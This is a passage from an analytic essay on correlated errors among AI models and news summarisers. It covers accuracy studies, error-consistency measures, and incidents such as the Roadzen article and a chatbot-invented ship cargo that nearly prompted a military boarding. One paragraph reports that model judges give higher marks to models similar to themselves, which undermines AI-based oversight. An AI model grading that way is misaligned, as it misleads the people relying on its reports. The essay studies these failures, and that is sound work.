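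The researchers had planted certain beliefs in participants beforehand, and those with the chatbot could use it to confirm and strengthen them. This could happen even with an unbiased model, because people could prompt it to support what they wanted to believe. If an optimist and a pessimist can each get the same chatbot to support their view, its users may disagree with one another more than the market shares imply.

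I would not put much weight on this as a safeguard, though.

The variety comes from people's own beliefs, which are much the same in a panic. Thousands of worried depositors who all ask whether their bank is about to fail steer the model in the same direction. The chatbot in the experiment also had a common effect on its users. They were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it than people with a search engine or no help, and they found investing less difficult and felt more confident in their choices.

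## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Relying on several models protects a market only if a document that misleads one doesn't mislead the others. The benefit therefore depends on how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap.

### How often the answers are wrong

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about the news, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%.

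The largest component of the 45% is sourcing problems, such as citing a page that doesn't support the claim, so the figure is not an error rate in the ordinary sense. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. This is the main reason Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as any other assistant. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Accuracy matters more than sourcing to someone about to act on an answer, and switching to another assistant would hardly have improved it.

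In some cases, the assistant misread a source it had cited. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presents the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. An investor who believed Gemini might have thought the tariffs affected far fewer companies than they did.

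The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small (362 answers and then 237). The first round used paid or business versions of three of the assistants, so the comparison may understate the progress. The share of Gemini's answers with accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

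NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found a change in the opposite direction. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The EBU and BBC quote NewsGuard's finding that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in 2024 and none in 2025. If 18% of responses in 2024 were false and 31% were refusals, 26% of the answers the chatbots gave were false. About half of the rise therefore came from answering more often, and the rest from giving less accurate answers. Even so, readers go to another source after a refusal, which they usually don't do after a wrong answer.

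Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But some models gave outdated facts as current, and several left out the same kind of caveat, presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a separate Full Fact (2026) analysis of fake images and false claims, several models gave misinformation, even on claims the charity had already written about.

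The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions built around foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly rejected the falsehoods. The AI summaries above search results, which people see without asking for them, did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). None of these tests repeats the EBU and BBC's, so they don't give a comparable error rate for today's models.

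### Questions that defeated several assistants

Equal error rates don't show that the assistants made the same errors, because each could have got different questions wrong. But several assistants did get some of the same questions wrong in the EBU and BBC study. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. These were single answers in Swedish and Dutch, so they show that the assistants could make the same mistake, but not how often they did.

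All four assistants also struggled with the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers to that question, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that the assistants often combined articles from different dates. They did badly on fast-changing stories, complicated timelines and detailed figures, which tend to be common in news that moves markets.

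Assistants that get a death toll wrong may give different figures, some too high and some too low, so their users are not all misled in the same direction. Assistants that rely on an outdated fact, however, usually make the same mistake. Every assistant that had missed the change of Pope named the same man, and every summariser that misses a company's new profit forecast will probably repeat the same old one. The false report about United Airlines in 2008 also repeated an outdated fact.

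### Counting shared mistakes

Researchers need a baseline to tell whether two models share more mistakes than they would by chance. Suppose two models each answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each gets 90 right. If their errors were independent, the second model would get about a tenth of the first model's ten wrong questions wrong too, so both would be wrong on about one question. Now suppose both are wrong on six questions and choose the same wrong option on four of those.

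| Number of questions | If errors were independent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81 | 86 |
| Only one model right | 18 | 8 |
| Both models wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 0.33 | 4 |

It would be misleading just to count how often the models succeed or fail together. They do so on 92 questions out of 100, which makes them look almost identical, but two independent models of the same accuracy would do so on 82. A measure named error consistency corrects for this by comparing the excess with the largest excess possible:

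Error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. When the two models are equally accurate, as they are here, it equals the correlation ρ in the variance formula.

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. In the example, the models give the same answer to 90 questions, compared with 81.3 expected by chance, so the score falls to 0.46. The full version of the measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

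*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: of the questions that both models get wrong, the share on which they give the same wrong answer. In the example this is four out of six, or 67%, against a chance level of 33%. The measure is easy to interpret, but it leaves out how often both models fail at once, so two models that almost never fail together could still score highly.

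### What the large tests found

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public collections of test results. The first, Stanford's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The second comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Wrong answers matched 42% of the time in this collection, compared with 13% expected by chance. In both collections, nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

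The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. The models' ratings deviated from the researchers' own in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. These deviations are less clearly errors, because a person's rating of a CV is a matter of judgement.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, if both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that their wrong answers match about 74% of the time instead of 60%. Goel and colleagues report the same trend with their own measure, and Ross and colleagues similarly found that more capable models make more similar trades. One likely reason is that good models avoid the easy mistakes on which weaker models differ, so their remaining errors are on questions that almost every model gets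 wrong. Another is that when a test's official answer is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and appear to share an error.

This trend is often taken as bad news, but more correlation doesn't necessarily mean more shared errors. If two models each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, then:

Chance that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

Two models can become more alike in their mistakes and still fail together less often, if both become more accurate. When each model is wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of questions. If the error rate falls to 5% and the correlation rises to 0.7, both are wrong on 3.6%. Those who think shared AI readers make markets fragile can still argue that people will check the better models less and act on them more.

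Kim and colleagues also simulated how similar judgements would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random, ranked the applicants with it and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about one applicant in 300 would have got no interviews. With real models, about one in five got none. The rankings were therefore far from independent, although part of the agreement may have been justified, since some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job.

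Asking a second chatbot to check the first is less effective for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key and found that all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

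### Forecasts and stock recommendations

Investors need forecasts more than answers to exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, and the three pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

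That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation itself produces a high correlation. Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half the questions have the answer yes, and two people independently make random forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. The figure of 0.77 therefore can't show by itself that the models share misjudgements, and the comparison with people is fair only if their figure comes from the same calculation on similar questions.

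There is better evidence that the models tend to err in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, but the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions that looked most suspicious.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected if people were simply learning the truth. This is weak evidence against influence, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Across five topics, the crowd's errors from before ChatGPT's launch already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Spiro suggests that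 the models learned human biases from their training data. That would fit the view that AI adds little to biases people already had, although five topics are very few data points.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from markets. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system queried Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek daily for recommendations on up to 24 large American shares, mostly in technology. All three recommended buying or selling the same share on the same day 189 times. All three recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets, and 95.6% of the time when the market had fallen over roughly the previous month.

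Zhang counts a recommendation as an error if the share price moves the other way over about the next month. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the variance formula, the models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent advisers. A majority vote among them was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

As with the Metaculus study, some of this correlation would appear whatever the models' reasons. If three advisers always say "buy", they are all wrong whenever the share falls, so their errors match perfectly. Zhang also reports a measure of agreement that adjusts for how common "buy" was, and it is much lower, at 0.64. The count of unanimous calls leaves out every day on which any model said "hold", so it misses cases in which one was hesitant.

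The models differ more in the full record. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls, Gemini in 8.5% and Claude in 1.8%. After a fall in the market, 98% of Claude's scored calls were still to buy, compared with 68% of DeepSeek's. Zhang's data come from one person's system and one market, but they include a severe test, a fall of almost 20% in the Nasdaq-100 index between 7 October and 20 November 2026. Advice to keep buying during such a fall would steady prices if the fall were unjustified, but would be a shared failure to react if it were justified.

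### How much similarity is too much

Gorecki and Hardt (2025) doubt that models are as uniform as these results suggest. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, they compared 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. Gorecki and Hardt conclude that models fall between a monoculture and each giving its own answer. Kim and colleagues' simulation excluded more people, perhaps partly because every firm in it rejected three-quarters of applicants.

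Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question the baseline in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their doubts carry some weight because two of them helped build the case that monoculture is a risk. Garg worked on the study with Kim, and Raghavan developed the 2021 hiring model with Jon Kleinberg.

The usual baseline treats all questions as equally hard. In the example with 100 questions, suppose instead that 80 are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has an even chance on each of the other 20. Each model still gets 90 right on average. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about five questions, while the simple baseline predicts one. The models in the example were both wrong on six, so differences in difficulty would explain about four of the five shared errors above the simple baseline.

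Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty with a method from the design of exams:

Chance of a right answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Applying this formula to the Helm data removed most of the excess correlation between models and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

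Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Their method can't observe a question's difficulty directly, so it infers difficulty from how many models get the question wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard, and the results don't show the blind spot. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models seemed hardly correlated. The correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

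They therefore leave open whether the models on HELM form a monoculture. They do find some monoculture on Hugging Face, because the models there fall into two clusters that seem to reflect who made them and how, rather than what they are good at.

The dispute over whether shared mistakes come from difficult text or similar training matters less for the risk of a shared error than for predicting how a third model would do. If six documents out of 100 mislead both models, they mislead both groups of users whatever the cause, and a market would react to the resulting orders in the same way. A third model with very different training might avoid mistakes caused by the first two models' similar training, but it would probably also struggle with a badly written document.

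### Whether the provider matters

Ross and colleagues found no significant effect when two models came from the same company, but they had very few such pairs. Kim and colleagues, with about 2,500 pairs on Helm and 60,000 on Hugging Face, estimate that sharing a company raises the rate of matching wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. In the CV test, the effect was about as small as on Helm and not statistically significant. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on Hugging Face, added another 7.6 points.

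These results are compatible. Sharing a provider probably makes errors more alike, but the effect is too slight for such a small test to detect. More importantly, models from different companies already make similar errors. On Helm, getting a second opinion from a rival company's model instead of another model from the same company would be expected to reduce the rate of matching wrong answers from about 62% to 60%, compared with 33% by chance alone.

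A company's name is also an unreliable sign of where a model comes from. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An investor who consulted both would have had good reason to think they were independent.

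Products that use the same model can also make different mistakes. Copilot uses OpenAI's models, but it had fewer sourcing problems than ChatGPT in the EBU and BBC study, perhaps because the two products search for pages and cite them differently. Such differences could prevent some shared errors, for example when only one product retrieves an outdated page. They would not help when both products have the right document and the model misreads it.

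### From test questions to summaries

Very little of this evidence concerns summaries. Kim, Goel, Jo and their colleagues rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, Spiro on forecasts and Zhang on stock recommendations. The EBU and BBC asked questions about the news and did not calculate how much the assistants' errors overlapped. None of these researchers gave several models the same company filing and compared the mistakes in their summaries. Most of the models in the correlation studies are much less capable than today's best.

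Two experiments described earlier come closer: Hu and Zhao's test with false ratings in analysts' reports and a test with summaries of video clips. Both suggest that different models can fail in the same way on the same material. But Hu and Zhao planted the error themselves, and the other test used only two versions of one short clip.

Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often different models make the same mistakes when summarising. Models often get test questions wrong because they lack some piece of knowledge, whereas a summariser is given the document. The tests also offer only a few wrong answers, so every model may pick the same one, while a summary can go wrong in many more ways.

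However, investors often reduce a summary to good news or bad news, which leaves only one way to be wrong. Suppose one model's summary presents a company's loss as a profit, while another's omits the loss and describes the growth in sales. The summaries share hardly any words, but both encourage people to buy. Comparing the texts would miss this shared effect, and Jo and colleagues say it is still unclear what baseline would suit free text.

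A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several models the same few thousand filings, have experts list the facts that matter in each, and record whether each summary was accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. If two models each misread 1% of filings independently, they would both be wrong on about one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, they would both be wrong on about 26 in 10,000. A few thousand filings would be enough to detect that difference.

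## What people did when AI summaries were wrong

Tests of error rates don't measure what readers do with a wrong answer, which is what matters for a market, and few cases have been recorded. In most of them, nobody seems to have acted on the mistake. But in one, a small company's shares fell by a tenth on the day an AI-written article misreported how its results compared with forecasts. In another, the US military prepared to board a ship because of an answer a chatbot gave one analyst.

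### The Roadzen article

Roadzen is a small Nasdaq-listed company that sells car insurance and software for insurers. On Wednesday 13 August 2025, it published its results for the three months to June in an official filing, *Form 8-K* (2025). Revenue had risen 22% to $10.9 million, and the net loss had shrunk from $48.4 million to $4.0 million.

The next day, the Motley Fool, an American investment website, published *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain*. It credited the article to JesterAI, its own system, which uses several language models to summarise investment news. The article reported Roadzen's results correctly but got analysts' forecasts wrong. The table compares the article's figures with the estimates in MarketBeat's *Roadzen (NASDAQ:RDZN) Releases Earnings Results, Misses Estimates By $0.01 EPS*.

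| | Actual result | Analysts' real estimate | Estimate in the AI article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 million | $11.4 million | $21.3 million |
| Earnings per share | loss of 5 cents | loss of 4 cents | gain of 1 cent |

A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it can fall after record revenue if they expected more. Roadzen's revenue was about 5% below the real estimate, a minor disappointment, but 48.7% below the article's estimate.

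The article credits its estimates to FactSet, a financial data company. Both estimates were far too high, so the system may have picked up figures for another quarter or company, rather than the model misreading anything. Readers were misinformed either way, but a better language model would not have prevented that kind of data error.

Readers would not have found the error by opening the filing, the usual advice to anyone who doubts a summary, because companies report their results and not analysts' forecasts. They needed a second source for the forecasts. The one clue was that the $21.3 million estimate implied analysts had expected revenue to more than double from the previous year's $8.9 million, which a careful reader might have found odd.

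The mistake spread quickly and was hard to remove. Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data* reports Roadzen's statement that Nasdaq.com, AOL and other sites shared the article. The Motley Fool corrected it on Friday, and Nasdaq took its copy down. AOL's copy was still online on Monday, and the German finance site finanzen.net still showed the wrong estimate in November.

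Another AI service, AllMind AI, which sells automated research to institutional investors, also repeated it. Its *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain* has the same headline as the Motley Fool's article and the same 48.7% shortfall, which it calls "severe". An investor who compared the two would have found two AI services in agreement, although AllMind AI had almost certainly taken the figure from the Motley Fool. MarketBeat's article, which software also generated, had the right estimates, but it describes Friday's trading, so it came too late to help anyone on Thursday.

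### Whether the article caused the fall

The evidence from the share price over the following days is mixed. The Wednesday and Thursday prices in this table are calculated from the later prices.

| August 2025 | Event | Roadzen's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 13 | Roadzen publishes its results | about $1.18 |
| Thursday 14 | The Motley Fool publishes the AI article | down 10.2%, to about $1.06 |
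| Friday 15 | The Motley Fool corrects it | down 4.3%, to $1.01 |
| Monday 18 | Roadzen issues a statement about the errors | up 11.5% by the afternoon |
| Tuesday 19 | | down 7.1%, to $1.05 |

Roadzen's shares fell on Thursday, when the false estimate appeared, and jumped on Monday, when the company publicly contradicted it. Both moves fit the idea that the article caused the fall.

Friday's fall does not fit this explanation. The correction was out, so anyone who knew the real estimate could have bought the shares cheaply from people who didn't, but the price fell further, on slightly less trading than usual. Perhaps few people saw the editor's note on the website, and the rest learned of the error only from the company's own announcement. But Monday's gain didn't last. According to Stocknear's *Roadzen Inc. (RDZN)*, the shares were back at $1.05 on Tuesday, about 11% below their level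 before the article. By then the error was public, so it can hardly explain why the price was still so low.

There were other reasons to sell in Roadzen's results. Revenue from its software for insurers, the business it promotes most, had fallen 12% in a year. Its cash had dropped from $4.8 million to $3.1 million in three months, though it raised another $4.5 million in July by selling new shares. It owed $20.6 million in short-term loans, and what it had to pay within a year was more than twice the assets it could expect to turn into cash in that time. Investors who read the filing closely on Wednesday evening could have sold on Thursday for these reasons alone.

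The time Roadzen published its results also matters. If it published after trading closed on Wednesday, investors could first react on Thursday, and the results could account for the whole fall. If it published on Wednesday morning, investors had most of that day to respond, which makes the article a more likely cause.

The share price often moves a lot. MarketBeat reported a 5.4% rise on a Tuesday when only about half the usual number of shares were traded.

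Most plausibly, the article worsened a fall that would have happened to some extent anyway. Dividing the 10.2% between the two causes would require knowing when each of Thursday's trades took place and, ideally, something about what the sellers had read.

Even if the article caused the whole fall, it took only about $9 million off Roadzen's value. On an average day, only about $350,000 worth of the company's shares changed hands, so thirty people selling $3,000 worth each would have made up about a quarter of the day's trading. A large company's share price is much harder to move, and many professional investors know its forecasts well enough to notice at once if an article doubled one. If a shared AI error moves a share price again, the company will probably be another one that few analysts follow, because misled readers make up more of the market for its shares and few other investors would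 recognise the error.

### Errors on publishers' own pages

Bloomberg News has far more readers among investors. In January 2025 it began placing AI-generated summaries at the top of most of its articles. By the end of March, at least three dozen of these pages had contained factual errors, according to a *New York Times* report that Darcy (2025) recounts in *Bloomberg and the Bots*. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication.

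Some of the errors were in news that people trade on. In a single week, Bloomberg took down two summaries of articles about President Trump's tariffs, one because it failed to attribute a claim about when the tariffs would start. Another summary, of an article about the sale of some steel mills, wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing the owner's plans. This could have led an investor to think the sale was less likely to go through.

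Neither account mentions anyone who traded on one of these summaries. The correct version was directly below the wrong one, which is probably the best protection against a summary's errors. But Bloomberg said the summaries would help readers decide which stories to read in depth, so it expected some people to read only the summary. A reader who left the page before Bloomberg removed a summary would also have had no reason to return and learn of the error.

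Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards. At that rate, three dozen failures would be expected in about 3,600 summaries. If Bloomberg published many more than that in the first three months, either its success rate was better than 99% or some errors stayed online.

Bloomberg also said that its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, both before and after publication, but members of its staff told Darcy that they could not stop the system from publishing errors. This dispute matters because many people see human review as the obvious remedy. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, called it irresponsible to have a model summarise headlines without it. If Bloomberg's staff are right, a company can have reviewers who are unable to stop errors from being published.

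Human review also failed at the *New York Times*. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in 2026 the paper printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quotation. The summary may have been accurate, but he had never said those words. The quotation marks also made readers less likely to question it, because people who have learned to be careful with a chatbot's paraphrase don't usually apply the same caution to a quotation in a newspaper. One person's use of AI therefore exposed the paper's whole readership to the error, including people who never use AI themselves.

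### False alerts on iPhones

Unlike Bloomberg's readers, who had chosen to open an article, people who had switched on Apple's notification summaries saw them on their phones without making any further choice. The feature condenses several alerts from one app into a line or two.

In December 2024, days after its launch in the UK, Apple Intelligence produced an alert under the BBC's name that read in part "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC judged the alert's other two summaries, of stories from Syria and South Korea, to be accurate. That would have made the false one more convincing to anyone who had already heard the other news.

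A similar error three weeks earlier had more potential to move a market. The *New York Times* had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Apple's summary read "Netanyahu arrested", according to a screenshot that a journalist posted online and that the BBC could not verify. Other false alerts under the BBC's name were about sport. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) mentions one that announced the winner of the world darts final before it took place.

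Nobody has said how many people saw these alerts, and TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* says only "an unknown number". Only the newest iPhones and some iPads and Macs could run the feature. As Willison understands it, each phone wrote its own summaries using a small Apple model stored on the device. If so, all the users relied on the same model but didn't necessarily get the same mistake, because the summary depended on which alerts were waiting on each phone. If someone had already cleared the story about Syria, for example, the model would have had different text to summarise.

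There is no sign that anyone acted on the false alerts, except to complain. Most readers could probably have done little in response to a report that a murder suspect had shot himself. Checking was also easy, because anyone who tapped on the alert would have reached a correct story in the BBC's app.

Correcting the mistake was much harder. The BBC had published nothing wrong, so it had nothing to withdraw. It complained to Apple in December but got no answer until January, according to *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, a BBC report republished by Ammon News. Apple then promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was not enough, and Apple suspended the feature for news in mid-January, about five weeks after the Mangione alert. A false report about a bank would need to be corrected much faster.

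In February 2025, Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, asked how long it would be before a headline distorted by AI did serious harm, according to Nieman Lab. Judging by Apple's feature, the answer depends more on what the headline is about than on how many phones show it. A false headline about a bank's solvency or an approaching storm would have given readers a reason to act.

### Warnings in a few words

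Official warnings are especially easy to distort because they use similar-sounding terms for different things. In the American system, a tsunami watch means a dangerous wave is possible, and a tsunami warning means one is expected or has arrived. A summary that confuses the two makes the same kind of mistake as "Netanyahu arrested", which reported an arrest when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant.

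A summary that exaggerates the danger in a warning may lead people to crowd the roads for no reason, while one that wrongly reports that the warning has ended may lead them to go back to the beach. The second error is probably worse. It resembles the omitted footnote in the earlier example of a failure to react, because an outside observer would see nothing unusual until the wave came.

People deciding whether to evacuate also have less time than investors do. An investor who sells by mistake loses money but can buy again the next day. Better-informed traders can profit from correcting the investor's error, whereas nobody profits from reversing a mistaken evacuation.

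Apple's suspension would not have fully solved this problem. According to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, it applied to news and entertainment apps, while summaries of other notifications continued in italics, with a notice that they might contain errors. Alerts from weather services or banks were presumably still summarised, and italics are a weak safeguard for someone who has a minute to decide whether to leave the house.

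### One analyst and a Chinese ship

In the clearest case of people acting on an AI system's mistake, the US military made plans to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. In September, the CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that it had come from a chatbot.

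The error started with a single person. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, retells CNN's account of what followed in more detail:

1. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the cargo was nuclear.
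2. The analyst used AI again, this time to write up the conclusion in the standard format of an intelligence report.
3. The report went up the chain of command and around the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
5. Someone looked into the basis of the report and found that the chatbot had made up the cargo. Officials called off the operation just before it was due to start.

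One of CNN's sources, all of whom are anonymous, said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not comment, and nobody has named the chatbot or said what the ship was really carrying. But several people described the preparations, and their accounts agree on the main points.

Only one person in this case asked the chatbot, and everyone else relied on a report that looked like any other, so the case does not involve many people relying on the same summariser. Using different models across the military would have made no difference unless someone had put the same question to a second model.

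It is still important evidence about how people behave. The people who planned the boarding were trained professionals with access to the underlying intelligence, and the stakes were very high. They still launched aircraft before anyone traced the claim to its source. The second use of AI probably contributed, because officers learn to treat a report in the standard format as careful work. CNBC's on-screen banner made the false tariff headline seem credible in a similar way. In both cases people trusted the claim because of where they saw it, and each further step made its origin harder to see.

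The urgency of a report of nuclear parts at sea may also have given people a strong reason to check it before using force, even though it left them little time. A fund manager who reads that a company has missed a forecast has just as little time to check and much less reason to.

### Checking against memory

People can check a summary by looking at the original again or by comparing the summary with what they remember. Relying on memory is quicker, and people who work with documents all day presumably do it constantly. Sim, Eiger and Kohno of Georgetown University and the University of Washington ran the video experiment described earlier with 328 adults. Their results suggest that checking from memory is unreliable, because a wrong summary can change what people remember of the original.

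This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on an experienced person to notice when something looks wrong. Suppose an analyst reads a bank's filing in the morning and an AI summary of it in the afternoon. If the summary turns a sale of loans into a loss, she may be surprised and reopen the filing. But she may instead come to remember the filing as reporting a loss, and then she would approve the summary in good faith. Her employer's records would show that someone who had read the original had checked the summary.

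The effect could also make people's errors more alike. Ten colleagues who read a filing will each remember it a little differently, and discussing it can reveal a misreading. If all ten then read the same wrong summary, their memories may shift in the same direction. If so, asking a colleague what the filing said would no longer be an independent check on the summary.

The experiment is less worrying for investors than for witnesses to an accident, though. An investor can reread the relevant line of a filing in a few seconds, while a witness sees the accident only once. Most investors also read the summary before the document, if they read the document at all, and the experiment used the opposite order. Reading the summary first might make them overlook what contradicts it in the document, but that would need a separate test.

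The result does support having the reviewer open the original and compare each claim with the text. The person who stopped the boarding evidently checked the basis of the report in this way. The BBC and Roadzen were in an even better position, because the BBC knew its own headline at first hand and Roadzen knew its own results, so neither had to rely on readers to notice the error.

### How far each error got

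The table sets the five cases against the four steps from a misreading to a crisis.

| | AI system made a mistake | Many people could see it | People acted on it | Reactions made the harm grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's alerts, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes, number unknown | None reported | No |
| Bloomberg's summaries, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None reported | No |
| Roadzen article, 2025 | Yes, perhaps from wrong data | Yes | Probably | No sign of it |
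| *New York Times* quotation, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, through the newspaper | None reported | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes | Only through one analyst's report | Yes | Officials stopped in time |

No case passed all four steps, and only Roadzen's may have passed the first three. When many people could see an error, it mostly gave them nothing to act on. The error that led to the most drastic action began with one person.

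These counts can't be turned into odds. Apple, Bloomberg and the *New York Times* are famous, so their mistakes made news even though the errors seem to have done little harm. A wrong summary that cut an obscure company's share price by a few per cent might never come to light unless the company noticed the cause and issued a statement, as Roadzen did.

In four of the five cases, a publisher or a phone maker showed the summaries to readers, and in the fifth a military report spread the error. None involves many people each asking a chatbot about the same document and getting the same wrong answer, which is what people who worry about shared summarisers mostly have in mind. Such a case would leave no article to correct and no alert to photograph, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

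## Whether a wrong summary could start a bank run

Traders who know that a bad report about a company is false can profit by buying its shares, which helps the price recover. Bank deposits lack this protection because a bank repays them at full value until its money runs out. A rumour therefore never makes deposits cheaper to buy, and someone who knows it is false can't profit by depositing more. She may even withdraw her own money if she thinks enough other people will withdraw theirs to make the bank fail.

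The standard account of bank runs is Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Banks let people withdraw at any time but lend the money out for long periods. This usually works because only a few depositors need their savings in any one week. But a bank that has to sell its loans in a hurry gets less than they are worth, so it can't repay everyone on the same day. Diamond and Dybvig prove that the same bank can therefore have two stable outcomes. If depositors expect one another to stay, only those who need cash withdraw, and the bank pays everyone. But when they expect a run, each does best to withdraw, and the bank fails even though its loans were sound.

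Almost anything can start a run, as long as depositors all observe it. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots, and write that the trigger "need not be anything fundamental about the bank's condition". A false AI summary could also start a run, but only if depositors all see it, and they may not all see the same chatbot answer.

### A bank with 100 of deposits

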